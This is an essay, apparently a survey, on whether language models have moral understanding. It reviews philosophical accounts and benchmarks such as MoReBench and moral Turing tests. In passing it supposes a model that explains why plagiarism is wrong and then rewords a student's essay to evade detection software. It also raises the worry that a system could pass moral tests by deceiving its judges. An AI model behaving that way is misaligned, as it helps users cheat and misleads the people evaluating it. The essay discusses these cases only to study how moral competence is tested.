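Riaz tried cases like these on family and friends who were native speakers of Urdu. When an author had got the facts right by chance, they all thought it made no sense to say that a reader understood but didn't know. When the reader happened to pick up a reliable book among bad ones, they thought she had both knowledge and understanding. The survey was small and informal, and Riaz notes that the Urdu word *samajh* can mean either knowledge or understanding, which might explain the answers. Still, I doubt the textbook case shows much when so many people don't share Hills's reaction to it.

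A language model is somewhat like the reader, since its training text mixes good moral explanations with a lot of nonsense. If Hills is right, a model that picked up a true explanation by luck could still understand it. On the view Sliwa and Riaz share, the model's understanding would also depend on how reliably its training sorts good sources from bad.

Sliwa also objects that Hills's list leaves out first-hand experience. George Orwell watched guards in Burma lead a prisoner to the gallows, and saw the man step aside to avoid a puddle. Until then, Orwell wrote, he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He didn't reason his way to this realisation, and it may not have made him any better at explaining what is wrong with hanging people. Similarly, a woman who has worked in a hostile office may notice small injustices that her colleagues miss, even if she can't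 explain them any better than they can.

A model's training text may well include Orwell's essay, but the model has never walked behind a prisoner as Orwell did. Sliwa thinks that even very detailed testimony is less rich than perception, and that people can't fully appreciate some things, such as the shame of a survivor of sexual assault, without having gone through something similar. But she adds that testimony and imagination can still help a person understand a lot. She also allows that the capacity for moral understanding can rest on different faculties in different people, so someone with weak emotional responses might compensate by reasoning carefully. On her account, then, lack of experience limits what a model could understand but doesn't rule out understanding.

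Her account is also more demanding because she takes knowledge to be a mental state whose content is available to guide what the person does. Anyone who thinks models have no mental states will therefore deny that they have moral understanding in her sense, however good their answers are.

### People who cannot give their reasons

Sliwa imagines Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. She does the right thing because it strikes her as right, and it strikes her that way because she responds to what matters in the situation. But she is bad at abstract moral problems, and when people ask for her reasons, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help.

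Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding. Hills would disagree, because Julie can't do much of what the six abilities require. Hills describes a virtuous person as a "moral compass" who typically uses her own moral understanding to make judgements. Intellectualism is the view that full virtue requires the ability to give reasons. On that view, Julie is a good person but not a fully virtuous one.

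One argument for intellectualism is that we go to people with moral understanding for advice, and advisers have to be able to explain things. Sliwa replies that Julie could help a friend who dreads seeing a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. She might listen and ask how the arguments usually start and who else will be there, until the friend sees a way to avoid a scene. Her friends could also learn by watching her. Croce adds that if moral exemplars are people whose conduct we admire and want to imitate, it would be strange to exclude Julie because she explains herself badly.

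Riaz points out that experts in other fields often can't say how they know something. When the Getty Museum was about to buy a supposedly ancient Greek statue, the art historian Federico Zeri found himself staring at its fingernails, which seemed wrong to him, though he couldn't immediately say why. Riaz thinks there are "silent experts" in morality too. She also imagines Tara, who has excellent moral judgement but grew up in a deeply religious society and wrongly explains her verdicts by appealing to an oracle.

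These cases are a good argument against treating explanation as necessary. They don't show that Julie lacks every ability on Hills's list, because in real situations she gets from the relevant facts to the right verdict. The dispute is mostly about whether moral understanding also requires her to be able to put the connection between the facts and the verdict into words and apply it to cases she only hears about.

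A language model is nearly Julie's opposite. Hills counts its fluent explanations as part of what understanding requires, though it must also get new cases right. Sliwa thinks good explanations can be excellent evidence of understanding in a person, but aren't what understanding consists of. She mentions philosophers who reason brilliantly about fairness but don't notice gender inequality right in front of them.

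Another reason to discount a model's explanations is that developers train it directly on explanations. In people, the ability to explain usually builds on an ability to notice. A small child will protest at getting less cake than her brother years before she can say anything about fairness. A model could learn to produce explanations without learning to notice much, so its explanations are weaker evidence of moral understanding than a person's.

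On Sliwa's view, a machine that never explains anything could also have some moral understanding, if its internal states counted as knowledge. An example would be a filter that only allows or blocks messages, but reliably blocks the cruel ones because of what makes them cruel. Hills's account rules this out because the filter can't explain anything.

### How a fact bears on what to do

Hills, Sliwa and Riaz all discuss understanding why something is right or wrong. In *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024), Samuel Dishaw argues that this leaves out something more practical. He describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price. The manager can correctly explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the medicine. But he asks why he should have to justify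 himself, and concludes that he should go ahead.

Dishaw thinks the manager not only doesn't care but also fails to understand how the wrongness of the plan bears on what he should do. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but can't resist the money. The weak-willed manager fails only to act on his conclusion, whereas the original manager never reaches it.

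A critic might say that someone who doesn't see wrongness as a reason can't know what wrongness is, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw replies that we can explain a fact without knowing everything about its nature. Alice may understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, even if she doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors.

Dishaw also describes the opposite case, in which someone reaches the wrong verdict but still understands a good deal. Anna, a journalist about to travel to a conflict zone, knows that the truth would keep her parents awake with worry, but that hiding it would mean lying to them. She decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong choice. She can't understand why lying is right, since it isn't, or why honesty is right, since she doesn't believe it is. But she has correctly identified what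 matters and given it some weight.

Defenders of Hills could say that Anna understands a smaller truth, such as why lying is wrong to some extent. Dishaw answers with Sartre's story of a student in occupied France torn between joining the resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Suppose the student's only moral belief is that he must join, and that this belief is false. He then understands no moral truth about his situation, but he still feels the pull of two real considerations. Dishaw admits that this version of the story is somewhat artificial.

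He proposes that moral understanding often consists in understanding how a fact supports or counts against an action. The fact must be true, and the person must be aware of it, see it as mattering, and be disposed to use it well when deliberating, but she doesn't need a theory. If you remember on Sunday morning that you promised to help a friend move house, and start looking for suitable clothes, you understand how the promise bears on what you should do, even if you don't know why promises bind anyone.

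This suggests a test that Hills's list doesn't include. Suppose a student pastes in a classmate's essay and asks a model to reword it so that the university's software won't detect the copying. A model might explain why plagiarism is wrong, pass every test in the table, and then reword the essay. It would look a lot like the hedge fund manager. To tell whether it was more like the weak-willed one, we would need to know whether it had concluded that it shouldn't help and whether something in its training had overridden that conclusion.

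The proposal also changes how we should grade wrong answers. An assistant that gives the son bad advice about his mother's diagnosis may still have recognised both her right to know and his fear of hurting her. A test that scores only verdicts would give it the same score as an assistant that gave the same advice but noticed neither.

### Whether a model only defers

All these accounts leave room for an objection about where a model's ethics comes from:

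1. A model gets its moral views from other people's words and from their judgements of its answers.
2. People can't pass on moral understanding by telling others what is right or wrong.
3. So the model has no moral understanding, and only defers to people who do.

The argument is appealing because philosophers are uncomfortable with moral deference. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* uses an example from an earlier paper by Sliwa. Sam sees a child drowning but worries about ruining his expensive new suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Nobody would mind if Sam had phoned to ask for the quickest route to the lake, but asking whether to save the child seems wrong. Many philosophers think his action loses some of its moral worth because he doesn't grasp for himself why it is right.

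Hills accepts a weaker version of the second premise. She says testimony usually can't pass on moral understanding, because people have to develop the abilities involved through practice. Her main target is what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim given without reasons. But much of a model's training text contains reasons, and the repeated corrections in training are something like practice. The later feedback is the closest to pure moral testimony, because it usually indicates which answer is better without giving a reason.

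Learning to predict text probably doesn't involve deferring to anyone, either. Sam trusts his friend, but a model learns to predict both a forum post saying plagiarism is fine because everybody does it and an honour code that forbids it, and it doesn't have to trust either.

Sliwa rejects the second premise. She thinks that if Eleanor and Mary talked about farming often enough over several weeks, Eleanor could come to understand why eating meat is wrong. This seems encouraging for a model, which is trained on far more conversation than that. But Sliwa also sets two conditions that are harder for a machine to meet. To learn from moral advice, a listener must have enough moral competence to tell good advisers from bad ones, and she must have the right concepts. Someone who has never thought about disability may accept that a remark is "ableist" and learn little more than that it is bad in some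 way. Sliwa concludes that moral testimony extends the understanding people already have and "does not create it out of thin air".

A child can build on what she has seen and felt, but a network starts without any such experience. Perhaps a model could acquire basic moral competence from regularities in some of the text and then use it to learn from the rest. Sliwa's argument gives no particular reason to expect this, though it doesn't rule it out. She also points out that people can't always put what they know into words. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her but been unable to convey it fully. A model that learns only from text would miss whatever people haven't written down.

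Croce defends a position between Hills and Sliwa, using a distinction from Boyd's earlier work. Understanding has an informational part, which a speaker can pass on, and a grasping part, which the listener has to supply. Grasping is sometimes easy. A student who already knows about intellectual property and can connect it with theft will grasp the point of "plagiarism is a form of stealing" just by making sense of the sentence. A small child could hear the same sentence and learn only that plagiarism is bad. On this view, whether a model can gain understanding from an explanation depends on what the model can already do with the concepts involved.

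Boyd reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deferential testimony from cooperative testimony, in which the listener's existing beliefs and concepts significantly shape what she comes to understand. Suppose a chemist tells a model that her lab allows people to reuse standard descriptions of methods, because no reader takes them as a claim to originality. The model then infers that people may also reuse safety warnings, but not the discussion of results. The chemist mentioned neither, so the model has done more than repeat her view.

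Early training is harder to describe as cooperative, because an untrained network has nothing to contribute. Boyd distinguishes a source of understanding, which justifies it, from a mere cause, such as a smack on the head that makes someone realise something. The text a network processes at the start may be only a cause. But a person who understood plagiarism after a smack on the head would still understand it, so learning from a mere cause wouldn't show that the trained model lacks understanding.

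In *Moral testimony*, a later paper with the same main title, Hills (2019) makes a related distinction between teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, and teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. People also learn much of their ethics from what others tell them, but we don't conclude that they are all still deferring to their parents. To find out whether a model has gone beyond deference, we have to test it on cases nobody has explained to it.

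## Recognising and weighing moral considerations

When the son pastes in the hospital letter, he asks for a translation and doesn't mention a moral problem, so the assistant has to find the problem itself. It needs to notice that his mother can't read the letter and will have to trust the translation, and to ignore details such as the letterhead.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: finding the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. In this case, the fact that the mother can't read the letter becomes a consideration against a false translation, because she would have no way to discover the truth. The assistant then has to weigh this against the distress the truth may cause her, and suggest what the son should do. These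 four abilities start with identifying the reasons in a situation, while Hills's six mostly concern the link between a reason and a verdict.

Delphi, a 2021 system trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, reproduced common intuitions well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that it lacked the deeper competence that moral reasoning requires. They compare such systems to one that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions, which would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, without needing to understand any maths.

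In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 papers and argue that a test of a language model's moral competence has to do more than check for acceptable outputs. Kilov and colleagues say that most tests use scenarios that already highlight what matters morally, that many score only the verdict, and that few check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Seth Lazar co-wrote both of these sceptical papers and the much more optimistic one with Zhu.

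### How MoReBench scores an answer

MoReBench tries to fix the second of these problems by scoring the reasoning rather than the verdict. To build it, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, and in others, an AI system has to decide what to do. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for a good answer to each dilemma. A second expert reviewed each set. The test has 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 for each dilemma.

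In one dilemma, a climbing team is close to a Himalayan summit where it could collect valuable medical data. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows mild confusion that may be altitude sickness. The team's physiologist says she can keep an eye on Alex, and the leader has minutes to decide whether to go on. An answer earns credit for considering that the other climbers may be in danger if the strongest one is struggling, and that turning back could cost the team its funding. It loses credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with the physiologist.

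Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for a critical fault. A language model called GPT-oss-120b acts as judge. It reads the answer alongside one criterion at a time and replies yes or no. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

score = 100 × (weights of good points made + sizes of weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sizes of all weights added together)

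Here is how this might work for the son's request, with criteria and weights invented for illustration:

| Invented criterion | Invented weight | Does the reply do this? | Points earned |
|--|--|--|--|
| Recognises the mother's claim to know her diagnosis | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recognises that the son wants to spare her distress | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Asks what she has said about hearing bad news | +3 | No | 0 |
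| Considers how she would feel if she found out later | +1 | No | 0 |
| Writes the false translation | −3 | No | 3 |

The weights add up to 12 and the reply earns 8 points, so it scores 67. An empty reply would score 25, because it avoids the one fault. In MoReBench, faults carry about a tenth of the total weight, so an empty reply earns much less.

The weights measure how important it is for an answer to mention a point, not how much that point should count in the decision. A criterion can give +3 for mentioning the lost research without implying that research matters more than Alex's life. Chiu and colleagues designed the weights this way so that a good argument for either choice could score well.

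The final answers of the 14 models tested scored 72.3 on average, ranging from 63.4 to 77.6. They met 85.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 64.9% of those about integrating the considerations. The models' "thinking traces", the reasoning they produce before answering, scored 55.0 on average. For most closed models the traces are only summaries of this reasoning, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its answers.

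It is hard to say whether 72 is a good score. Experts wrote careful essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and the two groups of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, but the paper doesn't make clear what scale these averages use. The experts did much worse than the models if the scale runs from 0 to 1, but slightly better if it runs from −1 to 1, as the paper's printed formula implies.

### When models write the criteria

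Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench underestimates models because it gives people and models different tasks. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might include, while the models had to write an answer. An answer can reasonably omit a consideration that its author knows about. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write at least 20 criteria for each of 100 dilemmas. They then asked the same judge whether each of the philosophers' criteria made the same point as something on the model's list.

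| Model | Share of the philosophers' criteria on the model's list, by weight (%) | Score of its open answers |
|--|--|--|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three rows support their argument. A model that can list almost 90% of what philosophers thought of can clearly recognise moral considerations, even if its answers mention fewer of them. The scoring even disadvantages the lists in one way, because a list has to name a fault to get credit for it, while an open answer only has to avoid it.

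The last four rows are harder to interpret. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their open answers are much worse than those of the leading models, yet their lists are about as good. Llama 3.1 8B did better on the lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models have enough moral knowledge and that later training determines how well a model organises it. This may be true, but a model can also match many of a philosopher's criteria by listing considerations without much discernment.

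Seven of the 20 Himalayan criteria, for example, would suit almost any dilemma, and they carry about a third of the total weight. They include weighing at least two competing values, stating a clear conclusion and explaining how the reasoning supports it. A model could put all of these on its list without having read about Alex. It would also get credit for listing "states a clear conclusion", whereas in an open answer it would have to reach one.

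A simple control would be to score the list a model wrote for one dilemma against the philosophers' criteria for another. If the mismatched list still captured 40%, a lot of the 86% would come from points that fit any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar report no such control, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the models' success depended on reading the case.

Broad coverage is still useful in an adviser. The son might read 25 considerations and find one he had missed. But a friend who understood his family would probably mention the two or three that ought to decide the matter, and a test that rewards long lists can't show whether an adviser has that understanding.

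### What only one side noticed

Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the models or only the philosophers raised. They included a consideration only if a measure of textual similarity and a separate check by GPT-5.4 agreed on which group it was unique to. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 considerations unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They ran this comparison on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique considerations, so the choice of cases favoured the philosophers.

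In one of these dilemmas, a music journalist called Alex must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers pointed out that the band's other members may be blameless, and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4 noted that Alex's lifelong love of the band might bias the decision, and suggested talking to an editor. All four points seem worth making.

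However, many of the models' extra points are more about how to reason than about the case. The largest category, which Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, accounts for 2,559 of the models' unique criteria and 542 of the philosophers'. It includes advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion, present both sides fairly and suggest practical steps. Another category, epistemic humility, accounts for 829 of the models' unique criteria and 285 of the philosophers'. Without these two categories, the models have 2,360 unique criteria and the philosophers have 1,715, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

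The philosophers raised slightly more unique criteria about consequences than the models (917 to 878), but the models raised more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 to 237). The models also raised deception and dignity more often. They therefore added substantive considerations, but the headline ratio exaggerates how many. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

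Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 wrote some of the lists and also judged which points were unique. Its lists had the largest surplus, at 4.44 to 1. This may reflect bias towards its own lists, but their length explains it at least as well. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, while the philosophers wrote about 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the shortest lists of the 11 models, also about 23 criteria, and had the smallest surplus, at 1.63 to 1.

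### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Despite their knowledge, models score only about 70 on their open answers, which Zhu and Lazar mostly blame on the criteria. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar argue that many of them require one particular line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite the ones that seemed too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

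One dilemma concerns a patient who is reluctant to take medication a therapist recommends. Answers originally earned credit for explaining that refusal would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward. Under the new criterion, they earn credit for addressing the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. The original seems unfair, because many good answers would never mention the therapist's uncertainty. A similar criterion in the Himalayan dilemma gives credit for conceding that going on may show more respect for the physiologist's advocacy on Alex's behalf.

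But MoReBench's instructions to the philosophers are partly responsible. They also required each criterion to be "highly specific to the moral case", and Zhu and Lazar left this requirement out of both the prompt they gave the models and the check they applied to the philosophers' work. The 44% figure also depends on GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three models they tried as judges. All three rated the philosophers' criteria as the least general of any source, but they unanimously failed a criterion in only 23.8% of cases.

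The rewriting also seems to have gone too far. In five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, scores on the changed criteria rose from between 52 and 59 to between 94 and 97, while scores on the unchanged criteria stayed between 84 and 89. If the rewriting had only removed unfair wording, we would expect the changed criteria to end up about as hard as the unchanged ones, but they became easier.

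As a result, scores on the test barely differ between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 on the revised criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models can organise moral considerations very well, but the scores might be high just because the test is easy.

Existing essays could help to settle this. To check the original criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately weak essays in the style of an average middle-school pupil who decides quickly and overlooks most of the people affected. The original criteria gave these essays significantly different scores from the good ones. The same weak essays could be scored on the rewritten criteria, and if they scored 85, the models' 89 would mean very little.

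### Whether a model can judge the answers

Almost every figure so far depends on a model judging, yes or no, whether an answer meets a criterion. Chiu and colleagues tested their judge on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria that two human experts had also marked. They measured agreement with the macro-F1 score, a standard measure on which 100 is perfect. Against one expert's marks, the judge scored 77 and the other expert scored 75. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second philosopher, at least for this kind of decision.

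Zhu and Lazar instead asked the judge whether two criteria make the same point, which is a looser standard, and they report no similar check against human experts. They also used models to decide which considerations were unique, which criteria were too narrow and what should replace them. Language models may share a bias towards broad, cleanly phrased criteria like the ones they write. If so, using three judges from different companies wouldn't remove it. Having a few philosophers check a few hundred of these decisions would be a better safeguard.

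### Mentioning a consideration and weighing it

Other results from Zhu and Lazar bear on whether models weigh considerations or only mention them. They paired 5,181 criteria written by philosophers with similar ones written by models, and scored the same answers against both. The answers met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. Zhu and Lazar attribute much of this gap to how the philosophers phrased and constructed their criteria.

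The philosopher's and the model's criteria sometimes differ in substance. In one dilemma, a research leader may have to retract a paper against the first author's wishes. The philosopher's criterion gives credit for considering the possible legal consequences and explaining how they affect the reasoning, while the model's gives credit for just acknowledging the legal risks. The answer met only the model's criterion because, according to the judge, it mentioned the lawsuit without explaining what difference it made. That explanation is a large part of weighing, so a test that omits it mostly measures recognition.

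The original criteria have a similar weakness. An answer to the Himalayan dilemma could mention Alex's safety, the funding and the risk to the others, then conclude in favour of going on because a career matters more than a life. None of the 20 criteria specifically penalises that ranking, so the answer could keep most of its points by stating a clear conclusion and explaining the reasoning that led to it. The test is meant to be neutral between reasonable rankings, which also makes it harder to mark down unreasonable ones.

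Some evidence about how models weigh moral considerations comes from an experiment in which Chiu and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an expert's essay, using 30 dilemmas for which experts had argued both sides. The three models tested changed their choice between 1% and 10% of the time when the essay supported the action they had already chosen, and between 81% and 92% of the time when it supported the other action.

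This is good evidence that a model's recommendation follows from the reasoning it is given, which is close to the last of Zhu and Lazar's four abilities. It is less encouraging about how well models weigh moral considerations. It would be wrong to call the models gullible, because the essay took the place of their own thoughts. But we might expect a model with a firm view of how much Alex's safety matters compared with the research to resist a well-written case for the opposite choice more often than these models did.

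Models also reason better with some moral theories than with others. In a companion test of 150 examples, Chiu and colleagues told models which theory to apply. The models' reasoning scored an average of 65.9 for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total good it does. The average was 58.0 for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7 for Gauthier's theory that moral rules are those self-interested bargainers would agree to. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two may be easier because philosophers have written more about them.

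Zhu and Lazar claim that models can weigh conflicting considerations. They are more cautious about models' recommendations, because scoring by criteria can't check whether an argument is logically sound. The same caution should apply to their claim about weighing. Their evidence is strongest for models' ability to find relevant facts and see why they matter, at least when the scenario already states those facts.

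### Finding what matters in an ordinary story

MoReBench scenarios set out the moral considerations. The Himalayan one describes the risk to Alex, the value of the data and what would be lost by turning back, and ends with the question of which should come first. Kilov and colleagues tested how models would do with less help, using six models from 2024 and early 2025 in two experiments. For each story, the models and the members of the public they were compared with had to identify the features that mattered morally, divide 100 points among them by importance, say why each one mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help.

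The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. The second used 12 new ones, based on unpublished stories about everyday situations. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language that might give the answer away. The new scenarios also mixed the important features with irrelevant details. In each experiment, almost 600 people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each task.

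| Task | Published scenarios: models compared with ordinary people | New scenarios: models compared with ordinary people |
|--|--|--|
| Identifying what matters | 4 of 6 better | 3 of 6 worse |
| Weighting its importance | 3 of 6 better | 2 of 6 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 of 6 better | No clear difference |
| Reaching a judgement | 1 of 6 better | No clear difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 of 6 better | 1 of 6 better |

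To see how big these differences are, we can turn the statistics into chances of winning a comparison. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number β for its skill, with ordinary people set at 0. The chance that a system's response beats the human one is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had the best result for identifying what matters, with a β of 0.33, which means people would prefer its response in about 58% of comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of 0.14, which corresponds to about 53%. In the second experiment, Claude's β fell to −0.35, the worst result of any model, though people would still prefer its response in about 41% of comparisons.

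The irrelevant detail may not have caused the drop. The models may have seen the published scenarios in training but can't have seen the new ones, so some of their earlier success may have been memory. The two experiments also used different stories and different human responses. A cleaner design would test the same new stories with and without the extra detail. GPT-4o was one of the three models that didn't fall below the human level, but it had edited the new stories, which may have helped it.

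The human responses were also better than ordinary people would typically give, because the researchers collected several for each story and used the best one, while they used each model's first response. This makes the models' results in the first experiment more impressive and their results in the second less damning. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help much with everyday problems, or perhaps the people comparing the responses couldn't recognise when it did.

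Even so, these results give reason to be less optimistic than Zhu and Lazar, who accept that a model can write good criteria and still fail in messier settings. Some of the models that could explain why a feature mattered and judge it sensibly were worse than people at picking it out of a story. Developers have since replaced all six models, and newer ones may do better. Zhu and Lazar's results can't show whether they do, because their scenarios didn't hide the relevant features.

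The results on missing information are also less reassuring than they look, because Kilov and colleagues asked every model directly what else it would want to know. If asked that, the son's assistant might well reply that it would want to know whether his mother has ever said how much she wants to hear. But the son only asks for a translation, so the assistant would have to realise without prompting that it lacks something important. A test closer to his situation would leave the mother's wishes out of the request and count how often an assistant asks about them before translating.

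## Whether right answers come from moral reasons

Most tests can't distinguish an assistant that responds to the mother's wishes from one that gives the same reply only because similar replies scored highly in training. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, existing evaluations mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's.

### Moral Turing tests

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed adapting Turing's game to morality. In the simplest version, the interrogator asks only moral questions, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail this test by being too good, because an interrogator might pick out the player who is never petty or selfish. So Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a comparative version. A judge reads about something a person did and something a machine did, without knowing which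 is which, and says who behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. Since people often behave badly, this is a fairly low standard.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that both versions rest on imitation. A system could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, and a system that could do better than people would get no credit for it. They wanted designers to verify the reasoning instead, by building systems whose reasoning people can inspect and whose behavior people can reliably predict from it. This standard is hard for language models to meet because nobody specifies their reasoning in a design.

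In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on GPT-4. They used ten pairs of short answers about whether and why an action was wrong, with one answer in each pair from a university student and the other from GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated the answers without knowing their source. GPT-4 passed the comparative version of the test because they rated its answers higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*. But it failed the simple version, because the same people did better than chance when asked which answers came from a computer. The researchers suggest that it may have failed because its answers seemed too good.

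*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the models' apparent moral superiority to their writing style. Students answering questions for a study have little reason to polish their prose, while GPT-4 writes in full, tidy paragraphs without being asked. If readers were rewarding the prose, the comparison measured writing quality, which the students didn't know they were being judged on.

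### Advice that readers prefer

A professional ethicist is a higher standard for comparison than a student. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. People recruited online, MBA students and a panel of ethics experts rated how useful the advice was, and the ratings did not differ significantly between Appiah and GPT-4.

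Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) describe two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that they considered the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

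The word "perceived" in the paper's title is important. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. He sees no reason to trust the average of many quick reactions over Appiah's judgement. His objection seems right for the hardest dilemmas, where good advice may be unwelcome or hard to appreciate. It is less convincing for the panel of ethics experts in the earlier study, who presumably could follow Appiah's reasoning.

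Terwiesch told Scientific American that it is hard to separate good moral advice from persuasive delivery, because a persuasive adviser can convince you that the advice is good. He added that GPT-4 had been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns and had in effect learned to imitate him, although the dilemmas in the study were new to it.

The design also has a gap that better raters wouldn't fill. Each rater saw finished advice on a fixed dilemma. Nobody changed the dilemma to see whether the advice changed with it, so we can't tell from the ratings which facts the model was responding to, or whether it worked out the advice or copied it.

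### The facsimile problem

When moral reasoning and an imitation of it give the same outputs, it is difficult to tell which one produced them. Julia Haas, May and their colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their *Nature* paper. Familiar cases are a poor test because the training text probably includes decades of commentary on them. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers therefore want adversarial questions that no model has seen, designed so that a model can't pass by guessing what people want to hear.

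One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a strange family tree. In one natural version, a man is infertile, so his father donates sperm, and the man and his wife have a son. The boy's genetic father is the man he calls his grandfather, and the man who raises him is his half-brother.

The case resembles incest, but the wife isn't related to the donor, and nobody has sex with a relative. The main reasons people give for condemning incest are abuse, coercion and the risk of inherited disease. Other considerations do matter here, such as whether the wife felt free to refuse and when the boy will find out. A model that had learned to condemn anything resembling incest would get this case wrong because it was reacting to the resemblance and not to the reasons incest is condemned. We would have some evidence that a model was following the considerations themselves if it discussed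 the wife's freedom to refuse and explained why the usual objections don't apply.

Such examples soon become familiar, because people discuss published cases online and later models train on those discussions. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new cases, and should probably keep the best ones private. A single success also proves little, since a cautious model might approve of the donation only because it approves of most medical procedures.

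### Changing one feature at a time

A better method is to change one feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes when it should. UAB Reporter describes a range of features, some morally relevant and some not, that testers could substitute into each question.

We can turn May's surprise party into such a test. Suppose Dan tells his wife that he has to work late. He is really at the pub, and his wife has asked him to stop lying about where he goes. In a second version, he is really decorating a hall for her surprise birthday party. A third version keeps the party but moves everything from Friday to Thursday. We ask two assistants about each version 100 times and count how often they call the lie wrong. The numbers here are invented:

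| Version | Assistant A says "wrong" | Assistant B says "wrong" |
|--|--|--|
| Pub, Friday | 84 | 86 |
| Party, Friday | 6 | 8 |
| Party, Thursday | 7 | 41 |

We can then calculate two shifts for each assistant:

relevant shift = |wrong(pub, Friday) − wrong(party, Friday)|

irrelevant shift = |wrong(party, Friday) − wrong(party, Thursday)|

Both assistants have a relevant shift of 78 points, so a test that used only the first two versions would rate them equally. But A's irrelevant shift is 1 point, well within what chance would produce over 100 answers, while B's is 33. The party affects B's verdict, but so does something irrelevant to whether Dan wrongs his wife.

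One difficulty with the method is that testers must decide which features are relevant before they can score anything, and that decision is a moral judgement. If Dan and his wife keep the Jewish Sabbath, a story about working late on a Friday evening could hurt her in a way that the same story on Thursday wouldn't. A model that raised this possibility might look inconsistent in the table, even though the difference it pointed out was relevant.

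The party is also a very familiar exception to the rule against lying. A model could learn from its training text that the words "surprise party" excuse a lie, without grasping why. We could keep those words but remove most of what made the lie innocent by adding that Dan's wife had a panic attack at her last surprise party and begged him never to plan another.

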